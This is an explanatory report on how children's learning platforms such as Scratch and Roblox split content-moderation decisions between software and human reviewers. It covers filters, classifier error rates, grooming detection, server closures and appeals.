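# Human review of content moderation on children's learning platforms: what to automate and what to escalate

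## The decisions a children's platform has to make

Content moderation means deciding which of the things users post may stay on an online service. On a children's learning platform, these include comments, chat messages, drawings, small computer games and questions typed to an AI tutor. Few operators could pay people to review all of it, so software usually checks it first. The software acts on some items by itself and passes others to a person, who may be an employee, a contractor or a teacher.

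The operator of a children's learning platform has to settle which decisions software can make alone and which need a person, what that person should see before deciding, and how to tell whether the person is judging the item or only agreeing with the software. Most of the published evidence comes from general platforms such as YouTube and Pinterest, and it only partly applies to children.

### One comment, from typing to appeal

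Take an invented case. A ten-year-old on a coding site opens a classmate's game, loses, and types "this game is trash, you should quit".

An automated filter checks the comment first. Scratch, a site where children build games and animations from drag-and-drop blocks and comment on each other's work, uses one. Scratch's *Why did my comment get blocked by the filter or muted?* says that the filter cannot work out the intention behind a comment and so sometimes flags acceptable ones. (To flag an item is to mark it as a possible breach of the rules, which software or a user can do.) In *what happened?*, a user called Julesvernebeales complained that a warning about personal information had stopped a reply that only mentioned watching a stream. That account is unverified, but it is a plausible example of a protective rule blocking an innocent sentence.

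"Trash" and "quit" are ordinary words, so the comment may get through. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the UK communications regulator Ofcom wrote after two years of discussions with six companies, describes what usually happens next. The item goes live within seconds. A user or a classifier may then flag it. A classifier is a program that estimates from past examples how likely an item is to break the rules. Flagged items join a queue for human moderators, and on many services they stay visible while they wait. Moderators see only flagged items, so the comment stays up if nothing flags it.

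Suppose the classmate reports it. Reviewing reports strictly in order of arrival could leave a dangerous message behind many older, less serious ones, so large services rank their queues. Meta's criteria, according to Ofcom, include how likely the item is to be a breach, how fast it is spreading and how severe the harm would be. Speed of spread is probably a poor guide on a children's site, because a message aimed at one child may reach only that child and still be the most harmful item on the site that day.

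A moderator now reads the comment and decides whether it breaks the rules. If it does, the moderator removes it and may also act against its author. Scratch, whose staff review reported comments and projects every day, warns the account and may block it, depending on what the child shared and any earlier warnings. The ten-year-old may then be able to appeal. On general services, the author of a removed item can usually appeal, and some services also let the person who reported an item challenge a decision to leave it up.

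### Seven decisions

That short history includes several decisions that are easy to confuse, but not two others, whether to tell an adult and whether to report to the authorities. The table lists all seven. Its times are rough judgements about what each situation requires.

| Decision | How soon | Can anyone undo it? | Who suffers if it is wrong to act | Who suffers if it is wrong not to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
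| Block a message before it appears | Seconds | Largely: the child can reword it | A child with something innocent to say | The child who reads it |
| Hold an item until a person decides | Software at once, the person within hours | Yes, apart from the delay | A child whose work sits unseen | Children who see the item while it waits |
| Remove a published item | Minutes to a day, by severity | Mostly: staff can restore it | The child who made it | Its target and everyone else who sees it |
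| Mute or ban an account | Minutes during live abuse, otherwise days | A mute can end early; a ban costs more to repair | A child cut off from friends, projects or lessons | The user's next target |
| Tell a parent or teacher | Minutes if a child may be in danger | No | A child who loses privacy or gets an unfair punishment | A child in trouble whom no adult helps |
| Report to the police or a child-protection body | At once if danger is immediate, otherwise within legal limits | No | A family under investigation | A victim who stays within an abuser's reach |
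| Decide an appeal | Days | Sometimes, on a second appeal | The target, if a harmful item returns | The author, if an unfair penalty stands |

A child whose message is blocked or held sees the same result, because the message doesn't appear in either case. But a person is supposed to review a held message, and if nobody is available to do that, the platform is in practice blocking it. Holding works better for a finished game, which can wait until the afternoon, than for a line of live chat, which is useless by then.

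A platform has to decide whether to hold a flagged item until a moderator reviews it or leave it up in the meantime. According to Ofcom, leaving items up means fewer wrongful removals, but real breaches stay up longer and more people see them. The children's app LEGO Life had a team check everything before it appeared. Such screening is uncommon among general services because it can cost a great deal and users may dislike it.

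Removing content requires different evidence from muting or banning the user who posted it. A comment is enough to show that it breaks a rule, but it is much weaker evidence that its author should lose an account. Unless the user is targeting other children right now, the decision about the account is seldom urgent, because removing the comment has already dealt with the immediate harm.

Telling an adult differs from the other decisions because information leaves the platform. Staff can restore a deleted game, but they can't take back a girl's message to an AI tutor once her father has read it. That is a reason for caution when a child swears, but a message about suicide needs a fast response. A platform that handles both with the same automatic alert hasn't really decided when to tell an adult.

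Reporting to the authorities is a separate duty from removal, and the UK recently made it law. Ofcom's *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse CSEA content* explains that, since 7 April 2026, in-scope services of any size where users share content must report any child sexual exploitation or abuse they detect to the National Crime Agency, unless they already report it to an equivalent foreign body. The duty covers grooming as well as images, so a chat message can trigger it. Before the change, some services had deleted such material without the police learning of it, missing chances to protect victims. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records that the new regulations sort reports into three priority levels by risk of harm, each with its own time limit. Ofcom tells services to call 999 if a child is in immediate danger, and warns that supplying false information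 in these reports is a criminal offence.

An appeal can correct mistakes in the other six decisions, but only those that someone can still undo. General platforms have often handled appeals badly. *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation*, a New America overview from around 2019, found that notices frequently failed to explain which rule a user had broken, that some appeal forms left no room for context, and that users could lose their accounts for a long time while waiting. Scratch gives a muted child a reason and a form for reporting mistakes, and says that staff use the answers to improve the filter. The form is not an appeal, because it may help other children later without lifting the mute on the child who filled it in.

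### Counting the errors

Software that scores comments can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an acceptable comment that the software treats as a breach, and a false negative is a real breach that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are real breaches. Recall is the share of real breaches that the software flags.

Suppose children post 10,000 comments in a day and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold, the score at which the system starts to handle a comment differently. Here are invented counts for two thresholds.

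| Flag comments scoring | Breaches flagged | Innocent comments flagged | Breaches missed | Innocent comments left alone | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 38 | 2 | 62 | 9,898 | 95% | 38% |
| 0.1 or more | 80 | 160 | 20 | 9,740 | 33% | 80% |

At the high threshold, almost every flag is correct, but 62 breaches go through. The low threshold catches four in five breaches, but two in three of its flags are against children who broke no rule. *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a commentary from the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), notes that tuning a tool to catch more typically produces more false positives. Accuracy, the share of all comments that the system classifies correctly, hides this trade-off. Software that never flagged anything would classify 99% of these comments correctly, while the low threshold, which catches 80 breaches, manages only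 98.2%.

An operator can use both thresholds at once. Software blocks the 40 comments that score 0.9 or more, two of which are innocent. A person reads the 200 that fall between the thresholds, of which 42 are breaches, and the rest are published. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of ways to spare moderators distress, describes a similar arrangement at YouTube and Spotify, where systems sort comments into categories such as public, held for review and likely spam, and people make the final decision on the ambiguous ones. The right thresholds depend on how serious each kind of error is, and once somebody has decided that, a simple rule can set them.

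All of this assumes that the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies: of the comments that score 0.8, about 80% turn out to be breaches. A classifier can rank comments sensibly and still be badly calibrated, in which case a score of 0.9 shows only that a comment ranks near the top. Calibration can also fail when the users change. Small learning platforms often buy their classifiers from vendors, and New America warns that off-the-shelf tools have limited reliability across platforms. Children's spelling, slang and play-fighting seem likely to make that worse. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), reviewing earlier research, notes that classifiers trained on standard toxic-text datasets struggle with subtle aggression, manipulation and age-inappropriate material, which are much of what a children's platform most needs to catch.

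The type of breach also matters. According to New America, software does comparatively well where developers have many examples and a clear definition, as with known child abuse images, and worse where meaning depends on who is speaking to whom. Operators have acted on this difference. In the last quarter of 2022, fully automated tools made 99% of Pinterest's removals for spam and 3% of those for self-harm and harmful behaviour, according to Pinterest figures cited by Ofcom. These percentages reflect how much Pinterest relied on software for each type of breach, but they don't measure the software's accuracy.

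Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. Reviewers find out which flags were wrong as they work, but nobody reads the comments that weren't flagged. At the low threshold above, 20 of the 9,760 unflagged comments are breaches. A moderator who read 500 of those 9,760 at random would expect to find about one breach.

### What changes when the users are children

On a children's site, the person who posts something harmful is often a child too, though moderation rules tend to be written as if to protect the public from an abuser. A ten-year-old who types "you should quit" about another child's game may have meant it as a joke, and the two may be classmates. The platform has a responsibility to both children. Reports may also be part of the quarrel. Scratch's *My project got mass reported or false reported* says that some users have been misusing the report system, and that staff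 restore work wrongly taken down because of reports.

Strict rules meant for adult offenders are hard to apply to children. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that certain services ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content, once the measure has passed Parliament. A ban is the least one would expect for an adult who trades such images. But a fourteen-year-old who was pressured into sending a picture of herself is a victim, and she may need her account to ask for help.

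A sanction that looks reversible to the company may be permanent for the child. If a school supplied the platform, a flag may reach a teacher and end up in a disciplinary file that the platform can't edit. Even if staff restore the comment an hour later, the file will still record that the child bullied someone.

Children probably appeal less often than adults, though this is inferred from what an appeal requires, not measured. A ten-year-old has to understand the notice, know that they can appeal, write an argument, and believe that an adult stranger will listen. Many will just accept the decision, or assume they did something wrong. A low number of appeals therefore does not prove that the software makes few mistakes.

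When a platform decides whether to tell a parent or teacher what a child has written, it also has to consider the power that adults hold over children. A parent can confiscate a laptop and a teacher can impose a detention, so telling them is a kind of sanction, even when the platform means it as help. *Designing Child-Centered Content Exposure and Moderation* (Saldías, 2024) argues that companies should not set one standard of suitability for every family, and proposes tools that let families guide what their children see and give reasons for each decision. In an example of a fourteen-year-old whose parents steer her feed, Saldías deliberately limits the parents' influence because they might otherwise force a child down a path of their choosing. The paper argues for this approach but does not test it, and it concerns what children read more than what they write. Parents' power is a greater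 concern with what children write, because the message may be about the parent.

### A person who only agrees

Given stakes like these, the natural response is to escalate a decision, which means passing it to a person, or from one person to another with more authority or training. But a person's name on a decision is weak evidence that anyone thought about it. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) tries to detect human involvement from outside by timing the warning labels on Bluesky, a general social network. Labels that arrive within seconds are probably automatic, and those that take hours or days suggest human work. This is a reasonable way to infer who handled an item, but it cannot show how well they did so, because a moderator who clears a two-day-old report at a glance leaves the same delay as one who reads the whole thread.

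Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can affect even a conscientious reviewer who opens the ten-year-old's comment and sees "bullying, 0.93" printed above it. Rubber-stamping goes further, in that the reviewer approves recommendations without forming any judgement of their own, perhaps because the queue allows only a few seconds for each. The alternative is independent review, in which the reviewer judges the original evidence before seeing the AI's verdict. Here that would mean reading the comment, the game and the children's earlier exchanges with the score hidden.

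Independent review takes longer, and a manager may struggle to see its benefit in the results. In the example above, a reviewer could confirm the 40 highest-scoring comments without reading them and be right about 38.

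## Scratch: a comment filter, user reports and human moderators

A group at the MIT Media Lab launched Scratch in 2007. *Children's Civic Engagement in the Scratch Online Community* (Roque, Dasgupta and Costanza-Chock, 2016) reports that by September 2016 its members, mostly aged 8 to 16, had shared more than 16 million projects and posted 87 million comments on them. The designers wanted members to chat. *From Hanging Out to Figuring It Out* (2026) recounts that Andrés Monroy-Hernández, who created the online community, meant it to be a place where children could also just "hang out". MIT now only hosts the website, which the Scratch Foundation, a non-profit, develops and moderates under its *Scratch Terms of Service* (2026).

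Comments and projects reach the moderators by different routes. An automatic filter checks comments as children post them and can temporarily mute the author. Staff rely heavily on other users to report problem projects, though the Scratch Foundation tells parents that its moderators also look for bad content themselves. Projects are harder to check than comments because they are programs, and an inappropriate image may appear only after someone has played for a while. *Content Hidden Behind Execution* (2026) analyses public Scratch projects at runtime for this reason. Parents can't turn off a child's ability to comment or share, but they can turn off comments on the child's own pages or have the child work offline.

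### What happens to a reported project

Enough reports can take a project down before any staff member has opened it. Scratch's help page on false reports implies this by inviting children to get in touch if they have waited a long time for staff to review a project that community reports removed. The page also says that if the notice begins "The Scratch Team has removed this project because", a staff member has already looked at the project.

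In effect, the reports place a hold on the project. Scratch doesn't publish how many reports this takes. A forum user, jvvg, wrote that the number may vary between projects and that the child who made the project also gets a short ban, which was 90 minutes in the screenshots jvvg had seen. Scratch promises on its own page that staff ignore "automatic bans" when deciding whether someone should get a proper ban, which supports part of jvvg's account.

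An experienced user defended hiding projects before review in a reply to *Why can't the Scratch Team actually review projects before taking them down?* (thenewfn2199, 2022). Moderators aren't always on duty, the user argued, so it is better for a really inappropriate project to disappear until one is. But thenewfn2199, the child whose project was taken down, said it showed only the Scratch cat shaking and repeating the start of its meow, and suspected that one hostile user had reported it several times.

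One user told thenewfn2199 that the removal sounded automatic. Another read the notice in a screenshot, found no mention of automatic removal, and concluded that a person had probably done it. Nobody settled the question. When told to write to Scratch, the child answered, "Not sure I'm allowed (by my parents) to email the Scratch Team." One thread can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a child may need a parent's permission to appeal by email, which a company used to adult customers might overlook.

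How long a project stays on hold depends on the moderators' queue. In January 2026, after new terms of service started a dispute about AI, Scratch Team moderator cheddargirl (2026) explained in *Do NOT add AI to Scratch* that users were filing reports that were really suggestions or complaints. These flood the queue, so moderators take longer to reach urgent reports, such as those about a child sharing personal information. Innocent projects on hold presumably wait longer too.

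### The filter and its mutes

Scratch overhauled its comment filter sometime before August 2024. The Scratch Foundation's *Updates to the Filter System* announced four changes and acknowledged two frustrations: the filter stopped comments that children thought were fine, and children didn't always know why it had muted them.

The filter would now give more information about why a comment was inappropriate, which addresses the second complaint. A child who typed a phone number and a child who swore need to learn different things, and they can't learn them from a mute with no explanation. Children would also see more information about how long the mute would last, and would be able to return "much more quickly". A shorter mute does less harm to a child who was wrongly muted, even if the filter makes just as many mistakes. Only the last change, better decisions about words and phrases, was meant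 to reduce the number of mistakes. The announcement includes no error rates from before or after, so it is hard to say whether it did.

Complaints continued in August 2026, when a user in *so why am I randomly getting a banned from commenting?* (2026) claimed to have been banned from commenting for a week after typing "hi" to a friend. Another user replied that the filter sometimes "acts up" and that it depends on exactly what the child tried to say. The user may have left something out, or a bug may have caused the ban. Either way, if a window showed the reason, the child hadn't understood it.

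A week earlier, *Comment Warning (Solution)* (cookirde, 2026) had proposed that the filter warn children before they send a comment and mute them only if they ignore the warning. The user mrsrec objected that children could then keep rewording a comment until it got through, so there would be fewer wrong mutes but also fewer deserved ones. The proposal's limit of about five warnings a day would slow this down, although children can tell each other what gets through.

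Explanations carry the same risk. The more precisely a message identifies the offending word, the more it helps a child get around the filter. Naming the rule without the word seems a reasonable compromise. A message such as "this looks like a phone number" is enough for someone who made an honest mistake.

### Misspellings and other languages

A filter that looks for listed words finds them only in the form listed. If "stupid" is on the list, a child can get around the filter by typing "stup1d" or putting spaces between the letters. The operator can have the software turn digits back into letters and delete spaces, but each fix catches some innocent sentences along with some evasions. For example, deleting the spaces in "this hit the wall" creates a swear word in the middle.

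Learned models have a related weakness. Roblox (2026), a gaming platform popular with children, reports that its small specialised models are good at finding words on a list but reason poorly, so they struggle with terms that are still evolving.

A teacher complained in *Younger students can user Scratch without supervision or not?* (ColegioItariri, 2026) that strong words in Portuguese pass through Scratch's filter. The example was *sapatão*, an insult for a lesbian that literally means "big shoe". Adding it to the filter's list would also stop a child from using it to describe a clown's costume, and a moderator who doesn't read Portuguese would have trouble telling the two uses apart. This is one school's account, and nobody has published the filter's recall by language.

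In the same thread a user called HollyEuca advised the teacher to keep pupils out of the busiest comment pages, which older children use as chatrooms. Users there sometimes post "filter bypasses". Scratch moderates the pages heavily, but comments appear so quickly that some bad ones are visible before staff can hide them.

Rafik Hounas, a manager at Roblox, said the company had disabled chat for users of every age in the United Arab Emirates and other countries because it lacked effective Arabic moderation (The National, *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, 2026). This protects children from messages that nobody can check properly, but it also blocks all the harmless ones. If ColegioItariri is right, Portuguese-speaking children on Scratch can still talk to each other but must rely on someone to report abuse.

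### Flora Tan's classifier

In *Algorithmically supported moderation in children's online communities*, Tan (2017), then an MIT master's student, tried to reduce the dependence on word lists. She built a collection of Scratch comments that people had labelled for inappropriate material, which she described as the first of its kind for children's comments. She also built a website where reviewers could read and label more comments. Their labels went back into the training data so that the model could learn new forms of bad language without anyone adding each one to a list. The best F1-score was 73%.

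F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If 1% of comments are breaches and the software flags every comment, recall is 100% and precision is 1%. Their ordinary average would be about 50%, but the F1-score is about 2%.

Tan's abstract gives only the combined score, and quite different filters could have the same score. Here are three, applied to the earlier example of 10,000 comments with 100 breaches.

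| Precision | Recall | Breaches stopped | Breaches missed | Innocent comments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 61 | 39 | 7 |
| 73% | 73% | 73 | 27 | 27 |
| 61% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 57 |

All three have an F1-score of about 73%, but the last blocks eight times as many innocent comments as the first, so an operator who let the model act alone would need to know which one it had. F1 also counts every error equally, so a missed home address, a missed "your game is trash" and a blocked joke all lower the score by the same amount.

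These figures may overstate the model's accuracy. Researchers often add extra breaches to a labelled collection because a random sample would contain so few. If half the test comments were breaches, a model with 73% precision and recall would have flagged 27% of the innocent ones. For every 10,000 comments on a site where 99% are innocent, the same model would stop 2,673 innocent comments and catch 73 breaches, so its precision would fall below 3%. Tan's collection may not have had this problem, but anyone using a published F1-score should check the mix of comments behind it.

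Newer classifiers score higher on some tasks. Roblox raised the F1-score of its detector for personal information from 63.41 to 90.52, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* (2026). This doesn't measure progress on Tan's problem, because spotting personal information is a narrower task than judging whether a comment is inappropriate, and the test data differ. At an F1-score of 90.52, a classifier still makes about 21 errors (misses and false alarms) for every 100 breaches it catches. At 73, it makes about 74. A model like Tan's would be useful for deciding which comments a moderator reads first, but a poor choice for muting children without human review, unless the operator let it act only on the scores where it was almost always right.

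### Children with a cause

Better detection wouldn't settle every case. Roque and colleagues studied five episodes between autumn 2010 and spring 2012 in which children used Scratch to campaign or to help run the community. They collected the projects, comments, and moderators' notices and emails, and interviewed the coordinator who oversaw moderation.

Children once protested against animal testing, and one project showed laboratory photographs, including one of a rabbit with part of its skin removed. The coordinator said the team wanted children to be able to protest on Scratch, but thought seven- and eight-year-olds were more likely to be traumatised by such pictures than to understand the issue. One parent wrote in about a child who was deeply upset by an animal-testing project.

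Moderators usually removed these projects and explained why. In their sample notice, they supported the child's right to speak out about animal testing, said the images were too violent and scary for younger users, and invited the child to share a version without those images. Some children did, but another complained that the removal was unfair censorship. In at least one case the moderators left the project up and labelled it "not for everyone", which made it harder to find.

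An image classifier could probably have correctly flagged the rabbit, but moderators would still have had to decide whether to remove the project or make it less prominent, and whether its argument would work without the photographs. The explanation also mattered, because children draw their own conclusions from a removal. One commenter wanted to remix an animal-testing project (publish an altered copy on Scratch) but worried about getting "flagged and banned."

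Scratch allows remixing, but some children regarded it as theft and formed groups to stop it. A 12-year-old founded one of these groups, the Scratch Security Services, which had more than 20 members. They checked whether a project was a copy before reporting it, and asked the copier to give credit. Moderators helped this group. Other groups flooded the accused child's project with aggressive comments, and moderators banned the attackers until they apologised and accepted that they had broken the rules.

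Members of either group might have written "you copied this". To tell the groups apart, a moderator had to look at what each did over many comments, which a filter that checks one comment at a time can't do. Automatic removal has a similar weakness, since twenty organised children may well be enough to hide a project, whether or not they are right about it.

Roque and colleagues chose their cases to show a range of activity, so we can't use the study to estimate how often moderators got such decisions right. The researchers had also helped to design and support Scratch. Their account is still good evidence of the options moderators used, several of which a system that can only block or allow lacks.

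### What Scratch has said about AI

Scratch announced an AI assistant for its project editor in July 2025. Its January 2026 terms of service gave the Foundation a licence to use what children post for purposes that include training AI models. Under those terms, the Foundation could block, filter, mute or remove content at any time but had no obligation to monitor it.

Many users objected. The Scratch Foundation replied in *Scratch & AI* that "right now, we are not training any AI models on Scratchers' data". It also listed limits for its AI features, including preventing harmful content and never undermining human agency. If the statement about training covers the comment filter, the Foundation isn't currently retraining the filter on children's comments, which Tan proposed and the terms would allow.

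In March 2026 a member of the Scratch Team wrote in *Do NOT add AI to Scratch* (2026) that the team was using grants to try AI tools and was not yet satisfied with how they worked. The discussion was mainly about AI for making projects, and neither the post nor the Foundation's statement proposed letting AI decide the outcome of user reports.

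## Roblox: automatic action on billions of messages a day

Scratch's moderators review what users report every day, but Roblox has far too much chat for people to read. Its users, many of them children, build and play games together and send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, or about 70,000 a second. At three seconds per message, reading them all would take more than 200,000 moderators working at any moment. Roblox is a gaming platform rather than a learning platform, but software there acts alone on most of what children write, and the company has published a rule for when software may do so.

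### The rule

In *How Roblox Uses AI to Moderate Content on a Massive Scale* (July 2025), Roblox says it deploys AI only when its performance is "significantly higher in both precision and recall than humans at scale". People handle rare and evolving cases, complex investigations and appeals, and help improve the AI.

Requiring both measures rules out software that reaches high recall by flagging everything. The words "at scale" make the test easier for software to pass, because no workforce could read 70,000 messages a second, and every breach that moderators don't read counts as a miss. A moderator who reads one conversation carefully may still judge it better than any classifier.

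Roblox users talk to each other for 1.1 million hours a day, and a voice classifier judges what they say within 15 seconds. By then other players have heard it, so the software warns the speaker on screen and can take voice chat away from repeat offenders. In July 2025 Roblox said that the classifier's recall was 92% higher than the first version's, at a false positive rate (the share of innocent items flagged) of 1%. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) shows that this was a rise from 30.9% to 59.1% in English.

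The classifier therefore still missed about two in five abusive clips. It could pass Roblox's test only if people missed even more. That is easy to believe if the comparison counts all the speech that no moderator would ever hear, but harder to believe if a moderator listens to the same clip. Roblox gives no figures for human performance in either case.

The "correct" answers in these tests also come from people. Roblox sends the same examples to several labellers, and if their labels agree at least 80% of the time, it concludes that moderators can apply the policy consistently. Below 80%, it rewrites the policy or the training. How strict this threshold is depends on the examples. If two labellers each marked a random 95% of items as innocent without reading them, they would agree on about 90% and pass. Roblox has a second check that would expose them. Its policy experts choose a "golden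 set" of examples by hand, which Roblox uses to test whether labels are correct as well as consistent.

### One message: the personal-information filter

Roblox's filter for personal information checks each message before anyone else sees it. By default, it blocks every phone number, address or social media name it detects, with looser limits for adults and for teenagers who have verified each other. Roblox (2025) reports in *Open Sourcing Roblox PII Classifier* that the software processes 90% of requests in under a tenth of a second, which leaves no time for a person to review them. On the company's own English test set, it had 98% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

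Even with figures this good, the effect on users depends on how rare breaches are. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 messages are breaches, and the software has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

- It flags 99 of the 100 breaches.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent messages, which is 9,999.
- Its precision is 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999), or about 1%.

About 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong. A moderator who spent 30 seconds on each flag would need 84 hours to find the 99 breaches. The false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%, for even half the flags to be right.

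One breach in 10,000 is a realistic starting figure, since Roblox says it detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the content users uploaded between February and December 2024. But *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, the university study that recorded about 2 million messages in four popular games, found that Roblox had masked part of 88,273 of them, or 4.3%. Either the breach rate in those games is far higher than the company-wide figure, or Roblox's filters together mask well over 1% of innocent messages. The study didn't check whether the masked messages broke Roblox's rules.

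Low precision is easier to accept for a blocked message than for a ban. The operator can also vary the threshold with the harm. In the second version of the model, Roblox sets the threshold at 0.55 for sharing personal information and at 0.10 for trying to move someone to another app. Roblox may have chosen the lower threshold because it considers a missed attempt to lure a child away worse than a false alarm, or only because the model gives such messages lower scores. An outsider can't tell which without calibrated scores.

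People do their work before the filter runs. They label examples, and moderators try to get personal information past the filter so that developers can train it on what it missed. Most of this work uses Roblox chat, so the model may do worse elsewhere. Its F1-score was 94% on Roblox's own data but 45% on a public data set. The public test was a poor fit because it used single sentences and the model was built to read conversations, but a school platform still shouldn't expect 94%.

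### Many messages: Sentinel

A filter that blocks single messages is poorly suited to catching grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust over days or weeks. In one exchange from the university study, Roblox masked the reply to a question about an address but did not mask a message about wanting to meet that day. The researchers used a large language model to pick out suspicious 50-line conversations, then read a sample themselves. They confirmed 54 of 80 that the model had labelled as grooming.

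Roblox has run a separate system for this, called Sentinel, since late 2024. *Open Sourcing Roblox Sentinel* (Roblox, 2025) describes how it works. The software collects chat in one-minute snapshots and turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures which of two collections the message is closer to. One contains chat from users with long, clean records, and the other contains 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment. "Hey, how are you?" is close to the first collection and "Where are you from?" is close to the second. Sentinel ignores messages that resemble neither.

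One "Where are you from?" isn't enough to flag a user, so Sentinel looks at a user's scores over time. It measures their skewness, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest. An average could miss an abuser who hides a few worrying messages among ordinary chat. Suppose two users each send 100 messages, which Sentinel scores from 0 to 1. Half of the first user's messages score 0.2 and half score 0. Ten of the second user's score 1 and the other 90 score 0. Both users average 0.1, but the skewness is 0 for the first and about 2.7 for the second. Using skewness also makes a talkative child less likely to look risky just for sending more messages.

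Sentinel passes the case to a trained analyst, typically a former CIA or FBI agent or another specialist, who decides what happens to the user. Naren Koneru, a Roblox vice president, said in The Independent's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* that staff then pull up the user's other conversations, friends and games. The analyst can therefore make a real judgement, based on much more evidence than the messages that raised the score, but starts out knowing that the software found the user suspicious.

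In the first half of 2025, Sentinel contributed to about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that receives reports of child exploitation. That is about seven a day, few enough for a person to examine each one properly. Roblox hasn't said how many flags its analysts rejected, so Sentinel's precision is unknown.

Sentinel's recall is unknown too. Roblox attributed 35% of the child endangerment cases it detected in that period to Sentinel, and by August 2026 the share was nearly 70%, according to PocketGamer.biz. But these shares include only the cases that Roblox found, not those that everyone missed. The university study can't be used to measure recall either. Sentinel alerts analysts and doesn't mask messages, so a grooming message that stayed on the screen may still have led to an investigation.

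### A whole scene: closing the server

Some breaches appear only when individually harmless things are combined, such as an approved avatar in an approved pose beside something a player has just drawn. In March 2026 Roblox announced a system that assesses avatars, text and 3D objects together. If the system repeatedly detects breaches in one server (a running copy of a game with its own group of players), it shuts that server down. The players' screens blur, they see a notice about the closure, and they can join another server.

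Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026) says that the system closes about 5,000 servers a day and that the company wants it to cover 100% of playtime. Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, told Knutsson, a technology columnist at Fox News, that the system is "fully automated in its evaluation of the entire scene". According to Roblox's *New transparency into proactive safety protections in Creator Analytics* (2026), human reviewers come in afterwards to measure the false positive rate every day and look into games with an unusual number of closures.

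Roblox aims to close servers only while the false positive rate is low, but it doesn't publish the rate or the limit. It says closures affect 0.006% of servers each day. If 5,000 closures are 0.006% of the total, Roblox runs about 80 million servers a day. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, it would wrongly close about 800 servers a day, or about one closure in six.

Closing a server also affects players who did nothing wrong. The personal-information filter stops only the author's message, and a Sentinel investigation concerns one user, but a server in the four games that the university researchers recorded can hold between 15 and 48 players. Game developers quickly noticed how someone might exploit this. One pointed out that a player could load an offensive building, wait for the server to close, join another and repeat until hundreds were down. This resembles the problem of organised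 false reports on Scratch, although one person might be able to do it alone on Roblox.

Roblox says it monitors for this daily and plans to move towards penalising individuals. To do that, it has to work out who caused the breach, which isn't always possible when several players built the scene. Until then, a reviewer looks at a wrongly closed game only after it has ended.

### Better on average

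Suppose users commit 1,000 breaches, of which 950 are swearing and 50 are grooming. Software catches 912 of the swearing cases and 20 of the grooming cases, while human reviewers catch 760 and 40. The software has higher overall recall, 93% compared with 80%, but it misses three times as many grooming cases. These numbers are invented, but overall recall can be misleading in this way whenever common, easy cases outnumber rare, serious ones.

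Roblox's voice safety lead, Hannes Heikinheimo, said in a 2025 conference talk that machines are more consistent in very clear cases, while people can still be better in rare cases and in those close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable (PC Gamer, *'Humans still surpass machines'*). Sending Sentinel's flags to analysts fits this view. It is unclear from the published rule whether AI has to beat people on each kind of breach or only on all of them together.

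An average can also hide large differences between languages. Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026) gives the latest model a recall of 61%, weighted by how much users speak each language. Roblox's documentation for the model has separate figures, all at a 1% false positive rate. The last column here is calculated from the other two.

| Language | Recall | Precision | Share of test clips that were abusive |
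|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% | about 3% |
| Portuguese | 51.0% | 61.1% | about 3% |
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% | about 20% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% | about 11% |

The model misses about 70% of abusive clips in Arabic and 32% in English. Its precision still looks better in Arabic because the Arabic test clips contained more abuse. If only one clip in 1,000 were abusive, precision in English would fall from 68.5% to about 6%, assuming the same recall and false positive rate.

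Roblox disabled chat in some countries because its Arabic moderation was weak. Passing difficult messages to people there would have helped only if the software could first find those messages, or if there were enough Arabic-speaking moderators to read everything. Moza Al Shoomi of the UAE Child Protection Association told The National that companies should test their protections in Arabic and its dialects before they give children chat. A small learning platform could do the same for each language its pupils use.

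Nearly all the figures for these systems come from Roblox, and no outside body has checked them. Checking may become easier because in August 2026 the company released its personal-information, voice and Sentinel software through ROOST, a group that shares open-source safety tools. Other people can now test the models on their own data, but they still can't see how the versions running on Roblox perform on real chat. Roblox also removed some details of its moderation from the public copy of its 2026 reply to Ofcom, to avoid helping people evade moderation. That is a fair reason, but an independent auditor could examine the details in private.

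### Appeals and retraining

According to Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), 1,813,995 (71%) of the 2,563,531 measures that Roblox took on its own initiative in the EU in 2025 were solely automated. The report classes every content removal as detected by software alone, but none of the 599,248 account suspensions and terminations. This suggests that a person played some part in all the account penalties, though Roblox doesn't say so, and the report also describes real-time suspensions for breaches in voice chat.

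EU users made 3,130,004 appeals in 2025. Roblox fully reversed about 12% of the appealed decisions, and 25% where the appeal concerned removed content. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so these percentages aren't error rates. Certified bodies outside the company provided a further check on a very small and unusual set of cases. They ruled on 89 disputes and overturned 27 decisions at least in part.

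It is unclear whether a person still reviews every appeal. Under the July 2025 rule, people handle appeals, and Roblox's *2024 Digital Services Act Transparency Report* said that "moderators holistically evaluate appeal requests". The 2025 report lists the same considerations but no longer mentions moderators, though this may only be a change in wording. The median appeal took less than an hour, which either a well-staffed team or software could manage.

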